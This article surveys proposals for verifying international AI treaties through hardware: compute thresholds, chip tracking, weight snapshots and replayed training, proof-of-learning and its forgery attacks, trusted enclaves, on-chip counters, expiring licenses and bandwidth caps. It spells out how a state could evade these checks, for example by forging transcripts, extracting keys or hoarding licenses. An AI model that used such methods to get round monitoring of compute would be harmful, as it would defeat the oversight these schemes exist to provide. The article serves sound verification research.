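# Hardware-Based Verification of International AI Agreements

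## What a treaty verifier must check and the hardware involved

Hardware-based verification of international AI agreements means checking a state's promises about AI by examining the machines that AI runs on. So far it exists mostly as proposals. Inspectors might count the chips, measure the power they draw, record the data passing along their cables, or switch them off and confirm that they stay off. The field borrows a good deal from nuclear arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), for example, adapts its framework from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The usual case is an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither will hold back unless it can see that the other is holding back too.

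No such bargain exists yet. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to open a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

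### Why compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, electricity, skilled people and computing power, and a treaty could try to control any of them. Proposals nearly always focus on computing power, or compute. Researchers measure the amount of compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) and its speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, takes an enormous amount of compute. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, the compute used to train such models doubled about every six months for a decade. The machines take up floor space and draw power, so outsiders can look for them. A government can withhold a chip, but not a file that anyone can copy. Chips are also easy to count, and few firms make or own them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures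 roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Baker and colleagues judged alternatives such as tracking electricity or algorithms more intrusive. Electricity runs everything from smelters to hospitals, so a verifier who tried to account for all of it would have to inspect the whole economy. Algorithms take up almost no space, so a verifier could search a country and still miss them.

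Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, concedes in the *Summary* of its verification research that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Algorithms also keep improving, so a given capability takes less compute over time, and a limit that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some a few years later.

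### From chip to data center

The smallest unit is the AI chip, a processor for the kind of arithmetic AI needs. NVIDIA's H100 is the standard for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists its peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. Other chips are converted into H100-equivalents by their peak speed, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 under the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The conversion leaves out memory and networking, so two stocks of chips with the same count may not be equally good for training.

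A server contains several chips, and a rack holds a stack of servers. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Fast cables and switches join racks into a cluster that can work on one job. A data center is the building or campus that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling.

An AI data center carries two kinds of traffic. Chips exchange data with each other over an internal network, and a much lower-bandwidth link carries requests and results to and from the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the route of an incoming request, which passes through a router at the edge of the site and a gateway that decrypts it before the internal network delivers it to a server or rack.

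Each level of hardware has different features that a verifier can use. A chip can store a secret key and sign records with it. A server or rack can sit inside a sealed case. A whole site has a power feed, an outside network connection, and doors where inspectors can stand.

AI computing sites vary widely in size. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container and 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment in November 2026, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every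 seven months since August 2024 and stood at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026.

Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI rented most of them from cloud providers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that states collect two kinds of declaration, one about who owns large clusters and another about what those clusters do.

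### Training and inference

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. Commonly, each group of chips processes a share of the data and calculates how every weight should change. The groups pool these corrections, called gradients, update the weights, and repeat the process many thousands of times. Inference runs the finished model without changing its weights. The chips process a request and produce the answer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

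Training a model and serving it to customers produce very different traffic. At two bytes per value, one full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights is two terabytes. A token sent to a customer takes up about 200 bytes, nearly all of it overhead, according to figures from Cankaya and colleagues. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using this difference by capping the bandwidth between each group of, say, 128 chips and everything outside it. Data would still move fast enough within the group to serve a large model, but the connection out of the group would be too slow for gradients.

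Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI points out, so counting chips cannot show whether a data center that a state describes as inference-only really is. Post-training makes the two uses even harder to tell apart. Developers refine a model after its main training run partly by having it generate large amounts of text and then training it on the results, and for much of that time the chips are doing inference.

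### What a treaty might forbid

Baker and colleagues give examples of rules that states might adopt. A treaty could require states to test frontier models regularly for risks to international security, halt work on a model whose risks nobody can manage, disclose every frontier model and the compute behind it, or accept limits on models for military use. All of these rules require much of the same checking, because the verifier must establish which models, data and code the chips ran before it can test anything.

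A compute threshold, which bans training runs above a set number of operations, is the easiest rule to state. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

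| Proposal | Training ban above | Monitoring or licensing above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, license above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, license above 10^18 |

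The bans set limits of 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and this thousandfold difference affects how much hardware a verifier must look for. At its 8-bit peak, one H100 needs about 16 years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cheat would need 16 chips to reach the lower limit in a year and 16,000 to reach the higher one. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak speed, and at 40 percent of it the numbers rise to 40 and 40,000. Sixteen chips fit in one rack, while 16,000 need a site of roughly 16 megawatts. The largest site of May 2026, running at full speed, would pass the lower limit in about eleven minutes and the higher one in just under eight days.

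### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. A verifier must check that monitored chips are not used to break the rules, confirm that all newly made chips go into monitored facilities, and find existing chips that their owners never declared.

In the framework of Baker and colleagues, the verifier checks that the declared work on the monitored chips took place as described, that it complied with the rules, and that nothing else ran on the same machines. For the last check, the operator has to account for enough chip-hours that the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 240,000 chip-hours to account for every day. How many can remain unexplained depends on the compute threshold. If the operator can hide 1 percent of the site's capacity, or 100 chips, those chips running at peak speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about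 two months but would take 160 years to reach 10^27.

Bringing new chips under monitoring means tracking each one from the factory to a declared data center, which is plausible as long as so few factories can make them. If that works, verifiers need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new ones can be diverted afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten nonetheless expect the search for hidden chips to be the first task to fail as thresholds fall, because smaller facilities leave fewer signs. They also found that existing proposals put more effort into supervising declared sites than into tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. That emphasis seems misplaced for a state whose main fear is a secret project, although they caution that research on detection may be harder to advance.

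### Prover and verifier

Researchers borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover operates the hardware and claims to comply with the treaty, and the verifier checks that claim. In a treaty between two powers, each side plays both roles. The verifier may have very little information. For example, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the prover controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, while the verifier has only the readings from one power meter that it trusts.

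Many of the proposals use two cryptographic tools, hashes and commitments. Suppose a data center sends its customers a day's worth of answers. A device on the outgoing line computes a hash of that traffic, a short string that changes if even one bit of the traffic changes. The rival government receives the hash but not the traffic, and the hash serves as the operator's commitment to what it sent. Months later, the rival picks that day and demands the data behind the hash. The operator must supply it to a secure facility, where the rival can run checks without seeing the contents. If the operator has altered anything, the hashes will not match.

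A commitment fixes a record but doesn't guarantee that it is true, because an operator that computes its own hashes could forge a log and then commit to the forgery. Attestation is meant to prevent this. A chip holds a private key that its owner supposedly cannot read, and uses it to sign a statement of which chip it is and what software it is running. It can also sign the hash, and the rival checks the signature with a matching public key. Baker and colleagues rely on secure boot for this, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Attestation also depends on the key staying secret. In discussing chips that report their own location, Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the report.

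The value of such tools depends on who is trying to defeat them. A domestic regulator usually faces a company, which may cut corners but has no intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart assume well-resourced states, and ask how the United States and China could each verify the other's activities. In the worst case, a government colludes with its AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers to deceive a rival with equally skilled engineers. The verifier must then assume that the prover has tampered with any machine it holds, and the prover has equal reason to suspect that a foreign monitoring device is there to steal its models.

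### Four views of what hardware can do

Experts disagree widely on whether hardware can meet that standard. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, estimates for building verification into AI hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

Some proposals would build verification into the chips, so that they record training for a later audit or report and limit their own use. Researchers who doubt that a chip can resist tampering by its owner prefer to put instruments outside it, on the network cables and the power supply. A blunter approach would gather the chips at a few guarded sites and seal or destroy any hardware that nobody can verify. Skeptics argue that no method of controlling hardware can secure a treaty.

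Much of the disagreement is about facts. The camps dispute whether inspectors could find undeclared chips and factories, and how much they could learn about a computation from its power use. They also dispute whether a state can trust equipment that its rival built, and whether it can prove compliance without giving away its models and military secrets. They disagree on how a determined government would cheat and how likely it would be to succeed, questions on which the record of chip export controls offers some evidence. They also disagree on how soon the equipment could be ready and how much it would cost.

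## The case for chips that record training for later audit

A data center training a forbidden model can look identical from outside to one training a permitted model, with the same chips running for the same number of hours, because only the code and data differ. One way to tell them apart is to have each chip keep a partial record of its work, which inspectors can later demand an explanation for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) develops a version of this approach that later proposals still build on.

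Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. The scheme therefore has to ensure that inspectors would probably discover a forbidden run within a few months, but it doesn't have to stop the run. It has three parts. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The chip's owner keeps a full record of every training run. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that inspectors know which chips exist and can draw a fair sample of them.

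### What the chip logs

A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards, one per chip. Every training step updates the shards, so each chip always holds its part of the latest weights. At random moments the firmware pauses the chip, copies the shard to the owner's storage and computes a hash of it. The firmware then either stores the hash on the chip, in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each copy.

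The hash commits the owner to the logged shard without revealing it to the verifier. In Shavit's examples, each chip logs a snapshot about once every ten days. More frequent logging would make cheating easier to catch, but chips in a training run are synchronized, so when one pauses to log, the others may have to wait.

Inspectors pick chips at random from the register and either visit the data center or have the servers shipped to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit doubts that a chip's own security would withstand a state with unlimited physical access to it, but expects most attacks to leave damage an inspector could see.

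### From a snapshot to a training run

An inspector cannot interpret a shard by itself, because it is only a list of millions or billions of numbers. The owner has to explain it with a training transcript. The transcript contains the code and settings of the run (including the random seed), every batch of training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the owner hands over only hashes of these records.

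Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks a few segments between neighboring checkpoints to repeat. A cluster that both sides trust, cut off from the outside world, loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, trains on the listed batches with the declared code, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the owner has lied about the data or the code, the two should differ. For the segment that ends at the logged snapshot, the owner also supplies the original shard. The cluster checks the shard against the chip's hash and then against the matching slice of the weights it has just computed.

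The verifier can calculate the amount of compute from the number of steps and the work in each. An owner could try to understate it by reporting one long run as several short ones, passing off the weights where each one stopped as the initialization of the next. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can reproduce them. Once a transcript has passed, the same cluster can search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model. Owners also have to keep transcripts of small runs, because a shard from a small run looks the same as one from a large run.

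### The chance of finding a snapshot

Suppose a treaty forbids training above 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors visit every 30 days and examine 60 chips each time. A state with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with twice the permitted compute. Snapshots from the first half of the run would not prove a violation, since the state could have stopped at the limit, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least double the limit. Shavit assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, 1,286 chips would finish the run in 180 days, and snapshots from the last 90 days would be incriminating.

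Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips to inspect. Solved for the chance p of finding at least one incriminating snapshot, it reads:

p = 1 − [1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))]^(s × T / Tm)

Here H is the limit in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip performs in a day, T is the length of the incriminating period in days, and C is the number of chips the state owns. Each chip logs f snapshots a day on average, and inspectors examine s chips every Tm days.

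H / aTC is the share of the chip stock that the cheat uses, here 1.29 percent. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one in 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has a 1.22 percent chance of exposing the run. Inspecting 180 chips over three visits gives an 89 percent chance of detection. Inspecting only 20 chips per visit would reduce it to 52 percent.

The number of chips inspectors must examine depends heavily on the limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the state would need only 129 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 630 per visit for a 90 percent chance of catching it. At 10^26 FLOP, six per visit would be enough. Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the state avoid detection, because more inspections would take place during the run. A government could also use a few chips from each of several companies, so inspectors would have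 to treat all of a country's chips as one stock.

Shavit estimates that catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. This would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors.

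The argument so far depends on the owner being unable to forge a training transcript to go with a snapshot. If the owner can forge one, finding the snapshot isn't enough to prove a violation.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgers

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of replaying segments to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief with only the final weights would lack the real trainer's record of the run. To save effort, the verifier would re-run only the largest weight updates in each pass through the data, because the researchers expected forged records to contain unusually big jumps. They argued that reconstructing a run backward from the finished weights would take at least as much computation as training the model.

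*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by Zhang and colleagues that doesn't require the forger to work backward. The forger places fake checkpoints along a straight line from invented starting weights to the stolen ones, then alters the training data so that training on it barely moves the weights. When the verifier replays a segment, the result stays close to the first checkpoint. The next fake checkpoint is also close by, so the difference falls within the permitted error.

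Fang and colleagues, who included several of the original designers, found that this attack works only when checkpoints are far apart, and the verifier decides the spacing. But they also developed attacks that took less computation and worked across different settings. One weakness was that the verifier checks the largest updates, so a forger who knows this can steer it toward updates the forger has chosen. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

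The problem is even harder under a treaty. A thief wants a forgery that takes less compute than training, but a state that has carried out a forbidden run knows the true transcript and may be willing to use as much compute again to produce a false one. Shavit calls this harder problem "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves it unsolved, though the verifier would have some advantages. The state must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests to expect, and verifiers can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. The chip could also log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when nobody can know what weights will result.

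Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested a statistical check on training data. Language models briefly overfit to examples they have just seen, so a checkpoint should perform unusually well on the batches listed just before it in the training transcript. But a model can show this effect for all the declared data even if it was also trained on undeclared data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, compared this check with their own method and found that the check could not reliably detect added data. This is a serious gap for a treaty, because added data may be what a state wants to hide.

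### What newer work adds

Liu and Sharma fingerprint the weights at every training step and replay a random 1 percent of the steps. They compute the fingerprint by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of vectors, which is fast and makes it difficult to change just a few weights unnoticed. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system caught nearly every addition, removal or substitution of data that was large enough to poison a model. It slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent. Its practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine and that the trainer supposedly can't copy or alter. That may be good enough for its intended use, a public leaderboard of research results, but an intelligence service would be a more capable opponent. Fingerprints taken by the chip itself would be more reliable evidence,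 provided that its firmware didn't falsify them.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the amount of training that has to be replayed. They divide a fine-tuning run into blocks of a few layers and a few steps, and re-run only a sample of the blocks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into. The client can check the work without seeing the weights, and no single machine has to hold the whole model.

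Other researchers want to replace replay with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition network. Their method avoids this problem by proving only how well a finished model scores on texts that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This could support a rule limiting what models can do, but it doesn't show how much compute went into training, and a state could submit a different model from the one it wants to hide. A snapshot from a chip would help here because it ties particular weights to particular hardware.

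Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a more ambitious design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The trainer publishes hashes of intermediate results throughout the run, a separate device records traffic between servers, and the auditor demands proofs for randomly chosen steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that proofs of single steps can be folded into one certificate for a whole run. Nobody has built the system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, but they estimate that it would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. They consider the riskiest step to be proving the backward pass of training, which computes the gradients, in the arithmetic that chips actually use.

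### What the firmware has to get right

A transcript is useful only if the chips logged accurately. Chips would need secure boot, the manufacturer would have to sign only firmware that logs, and chips would have to reject older signed versions that don't. An owner might delay installing the new firmware until just before an inspection, so chips would need to attest well in advance to the version they were running. These measures fail if the manufacturer is working with its own government and has built in a way to switch logging off. Shavit recommends open designs for the chip's security component, so that rivals can examine them, but treats supply-chain attacks as a wider problem that the scheme can't fully solve.

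Even firmware that hasn't been tampered with has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests also logging the program, so that inspectors can later work out where the weights were.

Shavit also worries about exemptions. The same chips run climate models and other scientific work, which the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to go without logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the state agreed to have monitored. In the example above, exempting 2 percent of the stock would leave enough unlogged chips for the entire forbidden run.

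Older chips present a similar problem. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. The stock is now far larger. Scher and Thiergart still think weight logging is worth trying on existing chips, to supplement records kept by the data center. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it needs one to five years of work.

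### Replay with noisy arithmetic

Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The order depends on how a chip schedules its work, so two honest repetitions of a training run gradually diverge. Allowing for this divergence also makes forgery easier, and Fang and colleagues point out that nobody has a precise enough model of the noise to set the tolerance well.

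One solution is to remove the noise. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, replayed training exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip by computing at higher precision and sharing a record of rounding decisions, but their largest model had only 117 million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact repeatability slows a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Larger models are harder because, when developers split individual layers across chips, the existing settings for repeatability reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89 percent. Fixing this would require new software.

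In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measure the noise instead. They ran honest training on ten GPUs, recorded how much the gradients differed, and set a boundary just beyond those differences. They compare gradients because a deviation can shrink by the time it reaches the weights. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. An attack designed to stay within the boundary could not change the model's behavior as intended. The same attack got past two other checks, proof-of-learning and a memorization-based one, in at least one setting each.

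That is a clear advance on 2021, but it comes from a commercial setting in which a cloud provider stands to lose a deposit if it cheats. The check also wrongly rejected up to 0.5 percent of honest work under fixed settings. At that rate, a thousand checks would produce about five false alarms, and between rival states each one could lead to an accusation of cheating. Faulty hardware is another problem, because a cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as silent chip errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of 10 million chip-hours.

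### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and inference

Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, fits the scheme fairly well. Jia and colleagues require a model that starts from existing weights to come with a training record for those weights, and so on back to a random start. Small jobs fit less well because they use too few chips for inspectors to have much chance of finding them, and Shavit leaves them out. Some methods also freeze the original model and train only a small add-on, so most snapshots of such a run would show only the declared original.

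Reinforcement learning is harder to record. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training favors whatever scored well. Since the data doesn't exist before the run, the owner can't commit to it in advance, and Shavit had no obvious remedy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds, so that a verifier with the same weights could generate the same answers. The verifier would have to replay both inference and training exactly. They would start with mathematics and coding, where a fixed rule can score the answers. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include some of the largest open models.

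Snapshots have a more basic limitation for inference, which leaves the weights unchanged. They can show which model a chip was running but not what the model was doing. The log would be the same whether the chip was answering customers' questions or writing practice problems to train the next model. If developers do more of their development work through inference, a limit on training compute will cover less of it, unless the treaty also requires a record of what models produce.

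*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes tests for compartmentalization, a property that inference naturally has and frontier training can't have. A data center that passed could show, without revealing its workloads, that it wasn't training a frontier model. It could then keep running inference without interruption, including inference that produces training data for a model elsewhere.

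## The case for chips that report on and limit their own use

Shavit's scheme depends on inspectors, who might not find a forbidden training run until much of it was over. Other researchers want chips to report on their own work automatically and, if governments agree, to stop when they reach a limit. Aarne, Fist and Withers described an early version in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the American think tank CNAS (2024). They wanted an alternative to broad export controls, and suggested that a government could change the chips' rules with a software update and rely on secure hardware to enforce them.

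*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to treaties. Ideally, a neutral inspector would examine everything both states were doing and announce only whether they had complied, but rival powers are unlikely to agree on anyone they would trust with their AI secrets. The paper proposes giving the job to a small processor next to each AI chip. The processor would inspect the code and data where they are and release only a conclusion, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute.

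This approach would scale well. Adding a million chips would require a million more small processors but few extra inspectors, whereas Shavit's inspectors would have to examine more chips as the stock grew. Early versions would still need occasional inspections because nobody would yet have good reason to trust them completely.

Chips that stop at a usage limit could also prevent violations. Punishment may not deter a terrorist group that doesn't care about it or a state powerful enough to resist it. Discovering a violation is also little use if the resulting model has already caused a catastrophe. Baker and colleagues agree that on-chip mechanisms offer the clearest view of what chips are doing, but consider the security problems severe and unsolved. The approach fails if the owner, which may be a government, can extract a chip's keys or bypass its circuits.

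### From a secret key to a signed report

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip can attest to its own activity. The chip first generates a public and a private key, ideally in a separate security module, so that the private key never exists anywhere else. The public key goes into a registry. At start-up, after the firmware passes the same signature and version checks as in Shavit's scheme, the chip "measures" the firmware by computing its hash.

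The chip then signs a report that contains this hash and anything else the verifier wants to know, such as a count of operations. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware. If the report has to include a random number that the verifier has just sent, the owner can't pass off an old report as a new one.

A valid report shows that a particular chip was running particular firmware, but it doesn't prove that the count was right. The security module can sign a false number, so the counting circuits need protection too.

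A trusted execution environment (TEE) extends attestation from firmware to the customer's own software. Cloud providers already use TEEs to run customers' programs without being able to read the customers' data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using them to document AI training. In EQTY Lab's approach, the server's main processor and the AI chip use their keys to sign a record of the software present at the start, along with a temporary key. The temporary key is used to sign all the code and data that the developer loads afterwards. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

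NVIDIA's H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the rest of the server, which is enough to protect work on a single chip. In April 2025, however, NVIDIA's early-access software for confidential computing covered only one server at a time, and the company didn't claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. NVIDIA had suggested that its newer Blackwell chips might also be able to encrypt the fast links between chips.

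Even a perfect TEE would not stop a data center's owner from running a forbidden program outside it, so the signed reports would still have to account for nearly all of the data center's chip-hours.

### A second processor beside the AI chip

The design of a commercial AI chip is mostly secret, so a rival government has little reason to trust what the chip reports. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a smaller processor with a published design that both sides could examine. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, required that nobody be able to bypass the checks without destroying the device, and that governments be able to change the rules on existing hardware.

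The AI chip, its memory and this "guarantee processor" would share a sealed enclosure. In the version Petrie and Aarne favor, all data and instructions entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through an interlock, where the guarantee processor could read or block them. If someone broke in, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

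The interlock's position determines how much traffic it handles. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, and 128 gigabytes a second with the rest of the server and the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all the memory traffic would require computing power equal to about 11 percent of the chip's own, compared with 3 percent for NVLink and 0.5 percent for the connection to the server and network. They would start with the network card, which other companies could replace without redesigning the AI chip. A network card handles only the traffic that leaves a group of chips, so the enclosure would have to contain the whole group.

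Traffic doesn't show what the chips are computing, since almost all AI work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare each operation as it happens and that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample to check the results. They want the processor to be powerful enough to check one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5 percent of the chip's work. At 10 kilobytes a second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of declarations every second, so the guarantee processors would have to share the work of analyzing them.

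Even these chips could not enforce some rules. A model that finds software flaws does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip cannot detect the difference.

### Counting operations

AI chips already have counters that programmers use to find out why their code is slow, but users can reset them. A meter used to verify a treaty must count only upward and keep its count when the power goes off. Writing every change to permanent memory would be too slow and wear the memory out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count every hour or so and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save it once more if the power fails.

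The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or traffic between chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, prefers clock cycles, which every AI chip can already track and are relatively hard to falsify. But cycles are a crude measure, because a chip working at 40 percent of its peak throughput can go through as many of them as one working at full throughput. The count therefore shows only the most work the chip could have done.

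A compute threshold applies to a model, which thousands of chips may have contributed to. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a log with a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. Whenever a chip sends data, the log goes with the data. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed.

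Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips exchanged only totals, chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 operations. With separate entries, the log shows 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

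A developer might try to restart the count by exporting a half-trained model and loading it again as "data". To prevent this, the guarantee processors could accept large files only after an auditor has examined them or a long delay has passed. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, training a model with 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months.

The method has gaps. The log travels with the data, so it misses computation used to produce outputs that are then discarded, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning for training a model. That could be a large share of the total computation if a developer generates many answers and trains only on the best. A developer could also train several models, each below the cap, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues think the small size of the components would limit the system's capabilities, but this is a guess about future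 AI designs.

### Licenses that run out

A meter can also ration compute. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid license, a signed file that permits a certain amount of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing such licenses in parallel with FlexHEGs, partly to reduce risks sooner. Petrie designed a basic version that manufacturers might deploy within a year, ideally through a firmware update that would also cover chips already sold.

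After starting up, the chip checks the license's signature against a public key in memory that the owner can't alter. The license names one chip, so the owner can't use it on another. Each license also has a serial number, which lets the chip reject any license it has already used. The chip then counts clock cycles and halts when it reaches its allowance. The owner can deliver the next license by any route, so the system works even in a data center with no internet connection.

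An expiring license is more reliable than an order to stop. The chip's owner controls the cables and could block the order, but can't produce a new license without the regulator's private key.

Licenses limit how much work a chip does but not what kind. At its 8-bit peak, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, so 195 chips with a month's allowance could together exceed 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed limit on training. The same licenses would also allow the chips to spend the month running a trained model for customers. A regulator would need other evidence, such as attested records of past work, before deciding whether to renew them.

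If licenses expire after a certain amount of work and have no end date, a state could also hoard them by leaving its chips idle, then use all the saved allowances when it was ready to break the treaty. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of how much the owner has used each chip. Alternatively, licenses could expire on a fixed date, but then each chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't tamper with.

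Firmware licensing relies heavily on one check when the chip starts up. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks throughout future chips, so that disabling one would achieve little. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

### Caps on bandwidth between chips

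A treaty could also restrict the connections between chips to allow inference but hinder training, as Scher and Thiergart propose. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a "fixed set", chips belong to a permanent group, or pod, with only slow links to the outside. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to and accepts only a certain number, which a regulator can change. Chips could enforce such limits by encrypting everything they send and giving the keys only to approved partners.

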